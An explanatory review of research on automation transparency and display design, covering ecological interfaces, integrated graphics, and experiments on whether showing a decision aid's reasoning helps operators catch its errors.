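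The two positions partly overlap. Endsley also wants refresher training when a system changes, and warns that explaining every action can overload operators. Some information clearly belongs either in training or on the display. Lyons regards training as crucial for understanding a robot's purpose and how it analyses information, neither of which changes from minute to minute. An officer needs the display to show when rain is hiding half the radar picture, because a briefing can't cover current conditions. The remaining disagreement is over information that changes during the work and matters most when the operator is busiest.

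Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, suggest varying the display with the phase of work, showing reasoning and predictions during planning or when uncertainty is high, and only brief level 1 cues when people have to act fast. This is a design proposal, not an experimental result, and it fits poorly with the original SAT model. Chen and colleagues thought the expected outcome was one of the two things an operator in a hurry would need. Li and colleagues also move planned actions from level 1 to level 3, so following their rule literally might hide the recommended turn when the officer had to make it.

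A designer can begin by timing the particular task. Suppose the officer has 60 seconds to begin a turn and spends 45 of them on the radio and looking outside. A written explanation that takes 20 seconds to read and check will not fit into the remaining 15, so its content has to go into a briefing. A ring around each tracked vessel might take three seconds to check, so it can stay on the chart.

The designer also needs to compare how often the system changes with how often operators are briefed. An accurate briefing before every voyage can keep operators up to date if the software changes once a month, but not if the system adapts during the voyage. A direct test is to ask operators, after an update, what the system will do in several situations, and compare their predictions with its behaviour.

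Researchers could compare groups of operators who get the same facts from a briefing, a live display, both or neither. Some trials would follow a change that the briefing did not cover, and some would put the operators under their heaviest normal workload. If Endsley is right, the live display will help most after the change, even when operators are busy. If Miller is right, busy operators will ignore the display or neglect other work to read it, and those with a good briefing will do at least as well without it. The researchers would need to measure hit rates, correct rejection rates and performance on the rest of the job. They would also need to run later sessions, because a debriefing can only help the next time.

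## How can graphics combine the information so that it is grasped at a glance?

An officer can check a ring drawn around a tracked vessel faster than a sentence naming the vessel, because the ring removes the need to search for it. When numbers sit in separate boxes, a person has to read each one, remember it and combine them. When the display draws the combination, the person only has to judge a length, a slope or whether something has crossed a line, which people do quickly and with little effort. Experiments since the 1980s give some support to the National Academies committee's advice to use integrated graphics, but the benefit depends on what the operator is trying to find out.

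### The drone and the headwind

In this invented example, an operator sends a drone to look for a missing hiker. The battery lasts 40 minutes. The planned flight takes 36 minutes, with 14 minutes out, 8 minutes searching and 14 minutes back, which leaves 4 spare. Then a headwind lengthens the return to 19 minutes, so the flight would take 41 minutes, one more than the battery allows.

| Display | What the operator sees | What the operator must work out |
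|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Battery 40, outbound 14, search 8, return 19 | Add the three legs, compare the total with 40, then find out what to cut |
| Text alert | "Plan exceeds battery by 1 minute" | Look up the three legs and find out what to cut |
| Bar with a limit mark | Three segments laid end to end, running past a line at 40 | Compare the end of the bar with the line, and choose a segment to shorten |

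Nothing in the table looks wrong, because 19 is as ordinary a number as 14. The operator has to notice that the number has changed and redo the sum. That is easy at a desk, but harder while watching three drones and answering the radio.

The alert adds up the times and attracts attention, but only after the plan has exceeded the limit. If the return had risen to 18 minutes, the plan would have needed exactly 40 minutes, and an alert set to appear above 40 would have stayed off even though there was no spare time left.

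The gap between the end of the bar and the line is the spare time, and the operator can see it close as the return leg grows. A faint outline of the original plan would show that the return leg is responsible. The operator can also see how much to shorten the search. Cutting it by 1 minute brings the end of the bar back to the line, and cutting it to 3 minutes restores the original 4 minutes of spare time.

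The bar is worse for exact values. If it is 10 centimetres long and covers 50 minutes, one minute is only 2 millimetres, and a busy operator could miss an overshoot that small. A designer could colour the part beyond the line and print "1 minute short" beside it, so that the operator gets the exact figure as well as seeing how the legs and the battery relate.

Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, designed a similar display for people supervising teams of naval drones. A row of squares represents a drone's full fuel capacity. Green squares mark the fuel for each leg of the mission, dark grey squares the expected reserve, and a red line the minimum reserve that safety rules require. When the operator considers an extra task for the drone, light blue squares show how much fuel it would use and whether the drone would still have the minimum reserve.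 Kilgore and Voshell had not yet formally evaluated whether this design concept helped operators.

### Which values belong together

The drone's three legs belong in one bar because the operator needs to know their sum. The psychologists Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell (1995) generalised this idea in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, which states that displays serving a common task or mental operation should be close together in perceptual space. Conversely, when the operator needs one value and has to ignore the others, that value should stand apart.

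*Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) lists ways to make values "close" besides putting them near each other on the screen, such as giving them the same colour, showing them in the same form (two dials instead of a dial and a number), or merging them into one object. For example, the artificial horizon in an aircraft uses a single moving line to show both how far the nose is up or down and how far the wings are tilted. Pilots need both values to make a level turn.

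Andre and Wickens tested colour and distance with students who had no flight experience. A screen showed five dials for 1.5 seconds. Three gave an aircraft's airspeed, bank angle and flap setting, and two were blank clutter. In about three-quarters of the trials, the students then had to estimate the likelihood of a stall, which meant combining the three values. In the rest, they had to recall a single dial.

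In the first experiment, with nine students, giving the three dials different colours slowed the stall estimates compared with a display in one colour throughout. In the second, with eight students, giving the three dials a shared colour that set them apart from the clutter made recall of single values less accurate. Both results fit the principle, but both show only that the wrong colour scheme for the task made performance worse. The benefits of the right scheme, better recall with different colours and better stall estimates with a shared one, were too small to distinguish from chance.

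Contrary to the principle, students were most accurate when the three dials were far apart and least accurate at an intermediate distance. Andre and Wickens attributed this to the blank dials, because the distance between relevant and irrelevant dials seemed to matter more than the distance among the relevant ones. A designer may therefore gain nothing by moving related boxes together if this also brings them closer to clutter.

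### Shapes that carry a meaning

A *configural display* arranges several values so that they form a shape. An *emergent feature* is a property of that shape that no single value has. For example, a display might show the flow into a tank and the flow out of it as two vertical bars, with a line joining their tops. The line is level when the flows are equal and slopes when the tank is filling or draining. The slope is an emergent feature, and the operator can see it without reading either value.

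An emergent feature, such as the slope of a line joining the tops of two bars, is useful only if it helps the operator answer a question they have. If the bars showed a drone's speed and its battery charge, the slope would mean nothing but could still draw the operator's attention.

Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, review several experiments on such displays. In a 2003 experiment, Furukawa and Parasuraman found that operators detected significantly more automation errors with a display that had an emergent feature than with one that kept the values separate. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the display with the emergent feature. In a 2004 experiment, Furukawa and colleagues drew the automation's intentions as dotted lines on a display of a simulated industrial process. Operators who saw the lines predicted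 the automation's behaviour better than those who did not, even in new situations.

The same review describes a less favourable result from Cummings and colleagues (2007), who gave operators of four simulated drones a display showing when several drones would need attention at the same time. Showing these conflicts without offering a solution worked no better than not showing them. The battery bar may avoid this problem because the operator can see which segment to shorten, but nobody has tested the invented display.

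Combining values can also make a fault slower to notice but easier to diagnose. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) summarises an experiment by Catherine Burns (2000) on displays for a simulated power plant. People noticed sensor failures fastest with a display that combined little, but they diagnosed the failures fastest and most accurately with the display that combined the most. According to Burns, the most integrated display helped because it showed how the data related to one another, although it did not show more data.

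### Drawing the limits of safe action

A designer could combine a complex plant's thousands of values in countless ways. Around 1990, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed a method for choosing among them, called *ecological interface design*. The designer identifies the constraints that determine what can be done safely, such as physical laws, equipment limits and rules, and shows them graphically.

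van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, trace the word "ecological" to the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people and animals use what they see to guide their movements. A driver, in this account, steers within a "field of safe travel", the stretch of road ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything. The driver sees the edges of this field through the windscreen. The operators of a nuclear plant cannot see whether as much heat is leaving a vessel as entering it. Their control rooms usually had all the necessary data, but not in an arrangement that made such limits stand out. The designer's job is to give them something equivalent to the windscreen.

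To find the constraints, designers use an *abstraction hierarchy*, a description of the same system at five levels. For the invented drone, it might look like this:

- **Functional purpose:** find the hiker and bring the drone home.
- **Abstract function:** the laws behind the work, here that the energy in the battery must cover the energy the flight uses.
- **Generalised function:** the processes involved, such as flying, hovering and filming.
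- **Physical function:** the components and what they can do, such as the motors, the battery and the camera.
- **Physical form:** where things are and what state they are in, such as the drone's position and its current charge.

Each level of the hierarchy shows how the level above is achieved and why the level below is needed. For example, the drone films to find the hiker, and it uses a camera to film. Designers call these connections *means-ends links*. A conventional panel mostly shows the bottom of the hierarchy, with one reading for each sensor. The battery bar shows the energy constraint near the top, and its segments connect that constraint to the flying and searching that use the energy.

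The same analysis can show the limits on what the operator may do next. The drone reaches the search area with 26 minutes of battery left and needs 19 to return, so it has to turn back within 7 minutes, or within 3 if the operator wants 4 minutes spare. A display could mark both deadlines on a timeline, or shade the area of the map from which the drone can still return. The operator could then choose any search pattern within those limits. If a decision aid recommends only one pattern, the operator has to work out whether the alternatives are safe.

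van Paassen and colleagues describe two working designs for pilots. One draws the climb that the aircraft can achieve against the terrain ahead, and allows for the few seconds it needs to pull up. The other shows where a pilot can move a point on the route and still arrive on time. The first covers seconds and the second covers much longer periods, and the researchers found that most ecological displays for vehicles serve only one time span. The drone's battery bar has this limitation too. It is useful for planning the next half-hour and no help with a tree ten metres ahead.

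The method can also show an automated planner's reasons. Suppose the planner sends a drone to a target although two others are closer. On an ordinary map this looks like a mistake, and the operator has to open a window for each drone to learn that the chosen one is faster and has the right sensor. Kilgore and Voshell instead made a drone's icon larger the sooner it could arrive, and more opaque the better its sensor suited the task. The operator can compare all the candidates at once and see why the planner chose that drone.

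When a drone loses communications, a typical display marks the place where contact ended, and the operator has to remember what that type of drone does next. Some fly on in the same direction, while others head for an emergency landing site. The proposed display draws the route the drone has been instructed to take, its estimated progress along that route, and the turn it will make if contact returns.

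These designs have little in common visually. A contributor to the approach wrote in *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018) that the title question rests on a misconception, because "ecological interface" refers to a process for exploring a field of work, not a form of display. An experiment on one ecological display is therefore weak evidence about another, since the two may share only that process.

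### Six crews in a nuclear control room

Most early tests used students and small simulations. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes a more realistic test, with six licensed crews in a full simulator of their own type of reactor. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern one turbine operator in each crew.

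Each crew used three kinds of display. The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, which lay out pipes, pumps and valves as a diagram. The advanced displays added small trend graphs and some configural graphics. The ecological displays came from an analysis of how the plant works.

The crews went through six scenarios. The plant's written procedures covered the faults in three of them, but in the others the operators had to reason out what was happening. The researchers split each scenario into a detection phase of five to ten minutes, before the first alarm, and a mitigation phase that lasted until the end. Experts had listed the desirable actions beforehand, and one of them watched the operators and scored each action from 0 to 3. The researchers then controlled for how difficult the operators had found the work.

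The ecological displays had a marked advantage in one of the four combinations of scenario and phase, the detection of faults that the procedures did not cover. In the other three, the type of display made almost no difference. The three-way interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

This advantage matters for transparency displays because operators most need to see what a system is doing when something unexpected is developing and no alarm has sounded. The advanced displays also had some configural graphics but did not share the advantage, which suggests that the choice of what to show mattered as well as how it was drawn. Lau and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Conventional design starts from the events designers expect, while ecological design starts from how the plant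 works, which remains relevant when something unexpected happens.

The theory had also predicted an advantage in dealing with the unfamiliar faults, but the study found none. Lau and colleagues suggest that the mitigation phase involved less problem-solving, and that the operators used the same controls with every display. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. The study also included only six crews, and the research programme that tested the displays had also designed them.

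### Checking automated advice in air traffic control

The nuclear crews were running a plant. Borst and colleagues instead studied people judging a computer's recommendations, using a graphic called the solution space diagram.

When a controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it on the radar screen. Direction from the centre of the ring stands for heading, and distance from the centre for speed. For each nearby aircraft, a triangle marks the headings and speeds that would eventually bring the two aircraft within 5 nautical miles of each other. A line shows the selected aircraft's current heading and speed. If the tip of the line lies inside a triangle, the two aircraft are in conflict, and moving the tip to any clear part of the ring will resolve it. The controller can check a recommended turn by looking at where it would put the tip.

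The experiment introduced a fault that is hard to see. The radar screen showed positions measured by radar, but the triangles used positions that the aircraft reported by broadcast. In the faulty scenarios, one aircraft's reports lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its real position, which put its triangle in the wrong place and could open a false gap beside it. An aircraft that steered into the gap would eventually come too close to another. The misplaced triangle made three of the four recommendations in each faulty scenario wrong.

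Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology took part. They knew the diagram well, but none had worked as an air traffic controller. Half of them used a display with additional links between its two parts. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft it belonged to, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation before the system carried it out.

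In complex traffic, the group with the links was better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with it (p = 0.046). In simple traffic, the links made no significant difference to diagnosis. The study had few participants and many measures, so a result this close to the significance threshold is suggestive at best.

Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions about the advice. The group with the links rejected more of the wrong recommendations, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups often accepted wrong ones. The main reason was that ten of the sixteen participants were trying to control the traffic themselves. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received a recommendation, so they clicked "accept" or "reject" just to clear the recommendation and then steered the aircraft as they preferred.

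Hit rates and correct rejection rates are informative only if operators accept a recommendation because they judge it to be right. Here they often clicked "accept" for other reasons, and Borst and colleagues concluded that the counts were a poor measure of whether people had noticed the fault.

A diagram of every safe option helps people check a recommendation, but it also shows them alternatives, including some they may prefer. The participants with the links used more speed changes and fewer heading changes than the others, apparently because they saw more ways to solve a conflict. This may be an advantage when the operator is free to choose, but it could cause trouble when the automation is coordinating many aircraft and people must follow a common plan.

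### When the constraints are unknown

Ecological design requires constraints that the designer can identify. Flach (2000), in *Ecological Interface Design*, treats finding them as a fundamental goal of the analysis and the basis for the interface. The drone's constraints include the conservation of energy, which its battery obeys, and the distance between aircraft, which aviation rules fix. No comparable law connects the pixels of a photograph to a neural network's conclusion that they show a hiker. A designer drawing an abstraction hierarchy of the network would have trouble filling in the levels between its purpose and its millions of numerical settings.

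The display represents the work rather than the software. Participants in the Delft experiment could check the advice against the traffic without knowing how it had been produced. The researchers had actually written all the recommendations in advance, without using an algorithm. Likewise, the battery bar works equally well whether a person, a fixed set of rules or a neural network proposed the flight plan.

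This reply is convincing when the system recommends an action and known limits determine whether that action is safe. It does not cover a system that outputs a judgement, such as "this is a hiker" or "this contract contains nothing unusual". The display can show the photograph or the contract next to the answer, but there is no limit line to draw. In *Ecological Interface Design*, which reviews more than thirty years of work, Bennett and Flach (2019) acknowledge a related gap, in that researchers have largely ignored fields such as information retrieval, where people's intentions shape the work more than physical laws do.

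### When the sensors are wrong

An ecological display can also mislead when its data are wrong. Suppose the drone's gauge reads 40 minutes, but the battery has aged and holds only 36. For the original 36-minute plan, the bar shows a 4-minute gap that does not exist. Vicente and Rasmussen worried in 1992 that operators would keep trusting a coherent picture after the information behind it had become unreliable.

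Defenders of ecological displays reply that showing how measurements relate can expose a bad sensor, because a false reading breaks a relation that ought to hold. If the flows into and out of a tank match but the level keeps falling, there is a leak or one of the instruments is wrong. Borst and colleagues cite several experiments in which people diagnosed failures better with ecological displays than with conventional ones. In one of these, by Reising and Sanderson (2004), people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display backed by a full set of instruments. The paper's title states that minimal instrumentation may compromise failure diagnosis with such a display.

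The reply therefore depends on independent measurements. In the Delft experiment, people could find the fault because radar and broadcast reports disagreed. If both parts of the screen had used the broadcast reports, they would have matched and both been wrong. The researchers calculated that even with two sources, the mismatch would be too small to see when the aircraft were more than 50 nautical miles apart. The drone's operator would need a second indication of the battery's condition, such as its voltage under load, shown where a disagreement with the gauge would be easy to see.

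Estimates cause a milder version of the problem. If the forecast puts the drone's return at 17 to 21 minutes, the plan needs between 39 and 43 minutes. A bar that stops sharply at 41 looks more certain than the forecast is. A blurred end that straddles the limit mark would be more accurate, but harder to read as a yes or no.

### The cost of building one

The analysis takes time and expert knowledge. Borst and colleagues state that ecological interfaces are not intuitive by default and that people always need some training to use them. The nuclear crews had seven hours of training. In the abstract of *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2015), Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek also acknowledge that their own work and that of others had led to several usability concerns.

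Industry has been slow to adopt the approach. Lau and colleagues noted in 2008 that nuclear plants were not yet using it widely, more than fifteen years after its introduction, and partly blamed a shortage of realistic studies. In aviation, van Paassen and colleagues point out that instruments and pilot training are heavily standardised, so a new display has to start as an addition to the existing ones. This can increase clutter and the crew's workload.

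Defenders answer that much of the work can be reused. Kilgore and Voshell expected many of their display concepts to carry over to other kinds of unmanned vehicle. The nuclear experiment suggests that designers can also save work by covering only part of a system. Its ecological displays covered only the turbine side, and operators used traditional displays for the rest of the plant, but the advantage in detecting unfamiliar faults still appeared. Lau and colleagues considered this mixture a weakness of the experiment but also typical of industry practice. A designer with a small budget could start with one relation that operators now work out in their heads, such as battery time against flight time, and test a display of it before analysing the whole system.

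## Does showing the system's reasoning lead to better decisions?

In the Delft experiment, people with the better-linked display diagnosed the fault better but were not clearly better at rejecting wrong advice. To test whether seeing a system's reasoning improves decisions, researchers need a task in which they know the right answers and can plant errors in the advice. Many have used a task in which an operator sends uncrewed vehicles on missions with help from an imperfect decision aid.

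### Choosing between two vehicles

A group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments with one version of this task, which *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The operator sees a map with two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water, and picks the better one for the mission. Each vehicle has three scores: its time to reach the search area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it will use. Lower is better on all three, and percentages show how much each score counts. Four symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic, but only those on a vehicle's path change its scores. A decision aid called the Recommender makes the same calculation and proposes a vehicle.

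In this invented mission, a thunderstorm on the aerial vehicle's path will add 10 minutes to its journey. The scores in the table do not account for the storm.

| | Weight | Aerial vehicle | Ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 45% | 20 | 26 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 60 | 40 |
| Fuel | 10% | 30 | 35 |

Without the storm, the aerial vehicle is better on time and fuel, which together count for 55%. With the storm, the aerial vehicle takes 30 minutes, so the ground vehicle is better on time and discoverability. Those two together count for 90%, so the ground vehicle is the right choice.

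If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it proposes the aerial vehicle. The low-transparency display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score, so the operator has to notice the storm and redo the comparison. The high-transparency display adds a table showing which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, and a bar graph for each score. Symbols above a bar show which conditions the Recommender counted and how much each condition added or subtracted. Here the aerial vehicle's time bar would show 20 with no storm symbol above it, although the map shows a storm on the path.

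The Recommender can also account for the storm but add the wrong number of minutes. If it adds 4 minutes instead of 10, the symbol appears, but the bar shows 24 and the proposal is wrong. If it adds 8, the bar shows 28 and the proposal is right despite the mistake. The researchers included some harmless errors like this so that participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

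The low-transparency display already contains all the information needed to find the right answer. In one of the group's experiments, students practising without any aid chose the right vehicle 86% of the time. The extra graphics show how the Recommender reached its answer, which should make its errors quicker to find.

### Early experiments with the SAT model

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) used a related task in which a software agent proposed a main plan and a backup plan for each mission. Every participant worked at three levels of transparency based on the SAT model: the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasoning, and the plan with reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with the level of transparency, but response times did not.

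Other results from the same research programme were mostly favourable. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers and colleagues (2016) found that performance rose with transparency, although people seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016) reported that people calibrated their trust better as transparency increased.

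Skraaning and colleagues reviewed this work in 2020 and concluded that it was too early to treat the SAT model as validated. The rise in trust that Mercado's team reported appeared only in particular blocks of the data, and the contents of each level varied between studies, as with the squad member displays.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed six early experiments in which people responded to a system's proposals. In three of them, greater transparency led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more wrong ones. The Western Australian group has repeatedly found the first improvement but not the second.

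### Letting operators choose the detail

One possible reason is that people do not read detail they have not asked for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues therefore let operators choose between the low- and high-transparency displays for each mission. They expected people who asked for the detail to value it more and process it more thoroughly.

In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. They used the low-transparency display for 50 missions, the high-transparency display for another 50, and their choice of display for the other 50. They had six seconds to look over each mission before the advice appeared and up to 24 seconds to decide afterwards.

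When given the choice, the students asked for high transparency on 39% of missions, although it added no waiting time and little clutter. Twelve never asked for it and four always did. The students tended to choose it when a mission looked hard. The average difficulty rating was 5.5 out of 10 for missions on which they chose high transparency, compared with 3.9 for those on which they chose low transparency. A larger financial penalty for a wrong answer did not significantly affect their choice.

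The second experiment, with 88 new students, dropped the six-second preview and put each display in its own block of missions. In the block that offered a choice, students started with low transparency and could click for more at any time. They did so on 43% of missions, and the average for the two experiments was 41%.

Choice did not improve sensitivity (d′) in either experiment. In the first, the hit rate was 88% with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% with a choice, while the correct rejection rate did not differ significantly. In an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues (2020), people who requested information as they needed it decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate.

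Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to conclude that the students asked for the detail too rarely. The students asked for it mainly on hard missions, where they were more likely to make mistakes anyway, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would confuse the effect of the display with the difficulty of the mission. The students may also have misjudged when they needed help.

Also unexpectedly, even fixed high transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity overall in the two experiments. This conflicted with the group's own earlier results, including the 2024 experiment with and without confidence ratings. In the first experiment, the preview may have given students much of the information in the graphics, and mixing the two displays may have kept them from settling into a way of using either. The second experiment had neither the preview nor the mixed displays, and its results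 were closer to the earlier ones.

The researchers pooled six of the group's experiments, including these two, to get a more precise estimate. On average, high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, increased trust and perceived usability, and lowered perceived workload. However, it did not raise the correct rejection rate, and it increased the bias towards agreeing with the Recommender.

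### More right advice accepted, but no more errors caught

The pooled result is stronger evidence than any single experiment, but all six experiments used very similar displays and came from the same group. As in the group's 2024 experiment, the gain in sensitivity came from less disuse, which has a large effect on overall accuracy. If an aid is right 80% of the time, raising the hit rate by 5 percentage points adds 4 points to overall accuracy, while raising the correct rejection rate by the same amount adds only 1.

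Much of the increased bias may also come from the higher hit rate, which lowers c even if people accept no more wrong advice. In the first 2025 experiment, the rise in the hit rate from 88% to 92% would by itself move c by about −0.12:

Δc = −[z(0.92) − z(0.88)] / 2 = −(1.41 − 1.18) / 2 ≈ −0.12

The measured change was −0.18, from −0.30 to −0.48. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages instead of each student's own rates, but it suggests that the extra correct advice accounts for about two-thirds of the change. The rest could reflect a drop in the students' correct rejections, though that drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

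Correct rejections are also harder to measure. With each display, each student in that experiment saw about 40 right recommendations but only about 10 wrong ones, so accepting one more wrong one lowered the student's correct rejection rate by about 10 percentage points. Any one experiment could therefore easily miss a small real improvement. The pooled analysis reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

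Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found the same pattern with stricter scoring. A hit counted only if the participant accepted the right vehicle and correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The 193 participants used a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable, with medium or high transparency. The medium display showed the final scores, and the high display also showed which conditions the Recommender had counted and how much each one counted.

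High transparency raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% and cut the time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5. It was particularly useful with the unreliable Recommender. With medium transparency, people rejected more correct advice from it than from the reliable one, but with high transparency this difference disappeared. They could judge each recommendation by its calculation instead of by the Recommender's record.

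The correct rejection rate did not improve. With the reliable Recommender, people rejected 67% of wrong advice with medium transparency and 65% with high transparency. The extra information reduced disuse (rejecting correct advice) but not misuse (accepting wrong advice).

### Why wrong advice still gets through

Researchers have offered several explanations. People may notice that the bars seem to support the advice but not compare them with the map. They may defer to the advice itself. Mosier and Skitka (1996) called this automation bias and described it as using an aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Or they may reasonably decide that checking is not worth the effort when the aid is usually right.

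To illustrate the last explanation, suppose that checking a recommendation takes six seconds and always reveals any error. An operator whose aid is wrong one time in three spends, on average, 18 seconds checking for each error found. If the aid is wrong one time in ten, that rises to 60 seconds. An operator with other work to do might sensibly check the better aid less often, although the errors missed could be just as serious.

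If that is what happens, people should catch a smaller share of an aid's errors as it becomes more reliable. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants with high transparency rejected 76% of wrong advice when the Recommender was 65% reliable and 65% when it was 90% reliable. This fits the explanation, but reliability had no such effect with medium transparency, and the overall interaction between transparency and reliability was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

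Removing the recommendation gives a more direct test, because people who have to make the decision themselves should have more reason to examine the information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the same graphics with and without a recommended vehicle. Different groups received no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount.

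Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at telling whether the system's information was accurate, at 94% against 93% (p = 0.04). That suggests closer checking, but the difference is tiny. They also chose the right vehicle less often, 85% of the time compared with 89% when they had a recommendation. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. The experiment therefore offers little support for withholding recommendations to make people think harder.

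The 93% figure also counts against the simplest version of the shallow-checking explanation. The information was inaccurate on 35% of missions, so even if every mistaken judgement had been about inaccurate information, the students would still have recognised 80% of it (28 of every 35 cases). But they knew they would have to judge its accuracy after each mission, so unlike operators in other experiments, they had a reason to check it.

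An operator who notices an error may still accept the advice. In the storm example, an operator might see that the Recommender added the wrong number of minutes but assume that the mistake did not change the answer. To check, the operator has to redo the comparison. The correct rejection rate does not distinguish this failure from failing to notice the error, so it is unclear which problem to fix. A display could spare the operator the comparison by recalculating the recommendation when the operator corrects a number.

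In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found that participants checked more and had a higher correct rejection rate on high-risk missions, which carried a financial penalty. Transparency reduced checking and did not make decisions more accurate. The experiment suggests that people catch more errors when they have a reason to look for them, and that a clear display may reassure them that they don't need to look. However, the 2025 experiment on choosing the level of detail used the same kind of penalty and found no effect on correct rejections.

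Some people may be willing to check the system but unable to do it well. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that greater transparency improved accuracy only for participants with better attention control, the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared decisions made after 25 seconds and after 12. Transparency improved accuracy but did not make up for the loss caused by the shorter time.

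None of these experiments directly recorded what people looked at before accepting wrong advice. Gegoff's and Tatasciore's teams both recommend tracking eye movements or hiding each piece of information until the participant uncovers it. These methods could help distinguish two different problems: never looking at the time bar, and looking at it, noticing the missing storm and accepting the advice anyway.

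### Results from other tasks

A meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found more favourable results. According to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), introducing or increasing transparency had a large effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

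These findings are compatible with the Western Australian results, because people who depend more on automation that is usually right become more accurate even if they catch no more of its errors. The meta-analysis also combined very different interventions, including displays of raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works, so a designer can learn little from its average about which to choose.

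A smaller meta-analysis by Rajabiyazdi, covering ten studies, did not find that transparency improves task performance on average. With so few studies and mixed results, the estimated average could be too uncertain to distinguish a useful benefit from no effect.

van de Merwe and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the studies they reviewed reported their statistics too differently. They found 17 experiments published up to January 2021 and grouped them by what the operator had to do:

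- In six experiments, people responded to proposals. The results generally favoured transparency, and it did not increase workload, but response times rose in some experiments and fell in others.
- In five studies, people supervised a system and intervened when necessary. Most found better performance, and several found better situation awareness or lower workload.
- In six experiments, people only watched the system. The evidence was unclear, partly because people with nothing to do but watch gave the researchers little performance to measure.

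This grouping is useful because understanding a system helps only if the operator can act on that understanding. But counting favourable and unfavourable studies gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The review also came out before several of the Western Australian experiments that found no improvement in correct rejections.

### When the automation follows the procedure

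The best evidence from experienced operators comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The first two concerned automation that works on individual components, such as interlocks that block unsafe actions and controllers that keep a value steady. The displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected, with separate displays for closer monitoring. The second experiment also tested spoken messages.

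Crews with this information responded faster to disturbances, noticed more departures from normal operation and achieved more of their goals. They also found the work less complex. The spoken messages improved the operators' ratings of their own situation awareness only if the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, the automation took over the operating procedures and started up the plant from cold. Separate displays showed the current step, any alerts, the actions still to come and those already taken. Operators without these displays had to infer what the automation was doing from the plant's readings.

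This time transparency brought no clear benefit. Crews with the extra displays were no better at achieving their goals, and their situation awareness and workload did not change. They also noticed fewer departures from normal operation and checked system information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had trouble following both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

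Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about assuming that the benefits found with component-level automation extend to automation that acts more like an agent. This caution matters more now that AI agents routinely carry out long sequences of steps. But the experiments do not show that the automation's role caused the difference, because the placement of the information changed too. Operators could see a valve's automatic activity beside the valve, but had to look elsewhere to follow the start-up procedure. Researchers could separate the two possible causes by comparing a separate display of an automated procedure with a layout that shows each step next to the equipment it acts on.

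### What can students tell us about experts?

The nuclear crews were unusual in having relevant experience. Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe's review used people with no expertise in the work, mostly students or local volunteers. Only four used people with relevant experience, and in two of those they were ordinary drivers.

Students are reasonable participants for some questions. The vehicle task requires people to combine numbers, notice discrepancies and decide whether to accept advice, as experts do. Recruiting enough nuclear operators or pilots to detect a small change in the correct rejection rate would be difficult and expensive. An experiment with students can at least show whether someone who has learned the basic rules can use the information on a display.

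Students were still learning during the second 2025 experiment by Tatasciore's team. High transparency made no difference in their first block of missions, but in the last block, students with high transparency had better sensitivity than those with low transparency (p = 0.03) and decided faster. The comparison involved only 58 people, but it suggests that a short experiment can underestimate the benefit of a display that takes practice to use.

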